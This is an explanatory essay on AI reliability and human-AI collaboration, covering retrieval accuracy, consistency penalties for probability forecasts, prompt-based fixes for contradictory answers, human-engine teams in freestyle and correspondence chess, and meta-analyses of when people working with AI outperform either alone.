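All ten players also learned by self-play, so they may share some blind spots. In one test position, by the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has three bishops that all move on dark squares, and White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. The team solved it. But a separate AlphaZero improved much more on a set of 53 such puzzles, from 3.6 to 96.2 per cent, when it could start training games from the puzzle positions, which people again have to supply.

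### Documents for rare facts

A language model that can't recall a rare fact may answer correctly if it first reads a passage that states the fact. In retrieval, a search program looks for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. One good document can then replace the many repetitions that a model needs to learn a fact in training. Retrieval can also avoid the reversal curse, which does not affect facts stated in the prompt.

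The benefit depends on the search. If r is the chance of finding a useful passage, a is the model's accuracy with it and b is its accuracy without it, the overall accuracy is

ra + (1 − r)b.

Retrieval can help with rare facts and hurt with well-known ones, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the search finds a useful passage in 80 per cent of cases. If the model is right about a rare fact 25 per cent of the time from memory and 95 per cent with a useful passage, retrieval raises its accuracy to 81 per cent. If it is right about a well-known fact 95 per cent of the time with or without a useful passage, but only 70 per cent when irrelevant passages mislead it, retrieval lowers its accuracy to 90 per cent. A system that retrieves documents only when the model is unsure could avoid some of this loss, if the model can tell when it is unsure.

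Endgame tablebases serve a similar purpose for chess engines, and their results are exact. But no document contains the right probability of a future election result, and GPT-5.1's forecasts contradicted each other even when it could search the news.

### Training on consistency itself

Developers can also penalise contradictions during training. If a model gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, the training procedure can minimise

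l = accuracy loss + λ(p + q − 1)²,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term doesn't require anyone to know whether the event happened, so developers can apply it to any number of questions about the future. As Fluri and colleagues point out, machine-learning researchers have long used related methods where correct labels are expensive, for instance by training a model to give the same answer for altered versions of an input.

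With p = 0.60 and q = 0.55, the penalty alone would push both numbers down equally, to 0.525 and 0.475. Suppose the true probability of the event is 0.90. The errors then change from 0.30 and 0.45 to 0.375 each. The total squared error falls by less than 4 per cent, and the forecast for the event gets worse. A model that gives every event a probability of 50 per cent would also avoid the penalty, so the accuracy term has to stay.

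In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, removing every contradiction likewise made a model's forecasts slightly less accurate.

### Whether one repair helps with other faults

Developers can only train and test on a limited number of rules, so they hope that teaching a model to obey one rule will make it more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues looked for this effect by changing the prompt, as a simple substitute for training.

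One prompt had the model write down the opposite of the question and answer both together. The model would then answer the same pair whichever of the two questions the user asked. Another prompt had it rewrite the question in a standard form and answer that version, so that different wordings would lead to the same question. The table gives the share of strong violations.

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
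|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, standard form | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard form | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

Considering the opposite question reduced GPT-4's strong negation violations from 19 to 5 of 175 cases, too large a change to explain by chance. Paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104, and violations of Bayes' rule from 30 to 35 of 51. Each increase is only five cases and could be due to chance. But both prompts made paraphrase violations more common in both models, including the one designed to reduce them. Fluri and colleagues think the models often failed to arrive at the same standard form, and that the instructions may have confused them.

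GPT-3.5 did improve on Bayes' rule with both prompts, so a repair can sometimes help elsewhere. In newer work, the adjusted forecasts of Paleka and colleagues did not reliably do better on other checks. Andrews and Sarkar put related questions in one prompt, which helps only if the user knows in advance which questions are related.

### Kasparov's shepherds

In his 2020 interview with Wired, Kasparov compared the human role to that of a shepherd who nudges a "flock of intelligent algorithms" and lets them do the rest. He said he would rather give a powerful medical AI to an experienced nurse than to a top professor, because he thought the nurse would know to add only a little, while the professor would want to challenge the machine.

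Freestyle chess, in which players may use any computer help, tests this idea. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, described the aim of such partnerships as "the highest level of chess ever played". The blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes his account of an early tournament in which teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill at directing the machines.

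A comparison of move quality is less clear. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used the later engine Stockfish 4 to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by engines alone. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking by how often moves matched Stockfish's choice, but did slightly worse than the engines in a ranking by average error size.

In 2014, thirty participants played a 29-round freestyle tournament in which they could choose before each round whether to let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 rounds, teams of humans and engines led engines playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. By the formula used earlier for correcting a value, a lead of this size needs about 113 games to stand out from chance, and the teams had played 96. They also had White more often,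 and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Against one private engine on powerful hardware, they won 4 games, drew 22 and lost 4.

Nickel thinks the teams gained mainly from their choice of openings. People could also compare engines that disagreed, and steer towards positions that the opposing engine was likely to misjudge, as Kasparov recommended against AlphaZero. But people also slowed their teams down and made mistakes. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists several games in the tournament that players spoiled by entering the wrong move. One player resigned when only slightly worse because he thought, under time pressure, that he had blundered.

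A game from the same tournament shows how much it can help to enter moves into an engine by hand. Black had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it as roughly a draw, and the player trusted them and went into an equal endgame. In later tests, Stockfish took about three minutes to find the check and Houdini took 80 minutes to show it. When the tester entered the check and the obvious moves after it, Stockfish needed only about half a minute to find the decisive rook sacrifice. But someone first has to suspect that the check is worth examining.

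### A bishop ending that engines misjudged

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes one of his earlier wins in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). The engines of the time recommended castling, which would have led to an ending where Edwards, playing White, had an extra pawn and each side had a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours. Edwards knew that Black could draw by blocking the dark squares, which White's light-squared bishop could not attack. He moved a rook instead and reached an ending with rooks and opposite-coloured bishops, which he won.

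This is one of the closest examples to what Kasparov had in mind. The engines overvalued the extra pawn in a position where the bishops made it useless, and a person who understood why found something better. But Edwards says such wins have become very rare since neural-network engines arrived. He took the world title with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error.

*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins in the next championship final. All 10 wins resulted from one player's death during the event, and ten players shared the title. The result suggests that human judgment no longer gives one well-equipped player much advantage over another. It does not show that people add nothing to their engines, because no engine played alone in the final, and a draw may be the right result of a well-played game.

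### When a person should overrule the machine

Experiments outside chess allow a more direct comparison of people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured each difference as g, the gap between two average performances divided by the standard deviation of individual performance. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

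People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

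A review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI helps only when the AI is wrong. Suppose people overruled it on 20 of 100 reviews (the experiment's real figure may differ). For the number of correct answers to fall from 73 to 69, they must have corrected 8 errors and changed 12 right answers to wrong ones. The AI was wrong in 40 per cent of the cases they chose, compared with 27 per cent overall, so they had some ability to spot its errors. They still made the result worse because the AI was right in more than half of the cases they changed. To improve on an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, a person would have to find cases where it errs more than ten times as often as usual.

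Later evidence for the overall loss is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in a newer and almost entirely different set of studies on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents selected the 420 papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The second comparison also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results.

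This comparison is also demanding because it identifies the better performer after the experiment, whereas a hospital or a chess player may not know beforehand whom to trust. If the AI's weaknesses are unknown, keeping a person involved may be sensible even if it somewhat lowers average performance. But the person can also introduce an error, as when Waymo's remote assistant told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

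This evidence only partly supports Kasparov's preference for the nurse. People who are worse than the machine should change very little, but an expert who really is better can add a good deal. Neither analysis compares nurses with professors, and an expert may also overestimate how often the machine is wrong.

The shepherd in his image chooses where to send the machine rather than overruling its answers, and leaves the calculation to it, as the freestyle players did with their openings. Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, whether the baseline was people alone or the better of people and AI working alone. Those studies differed in other respects, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis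 to test in controlled experiments.
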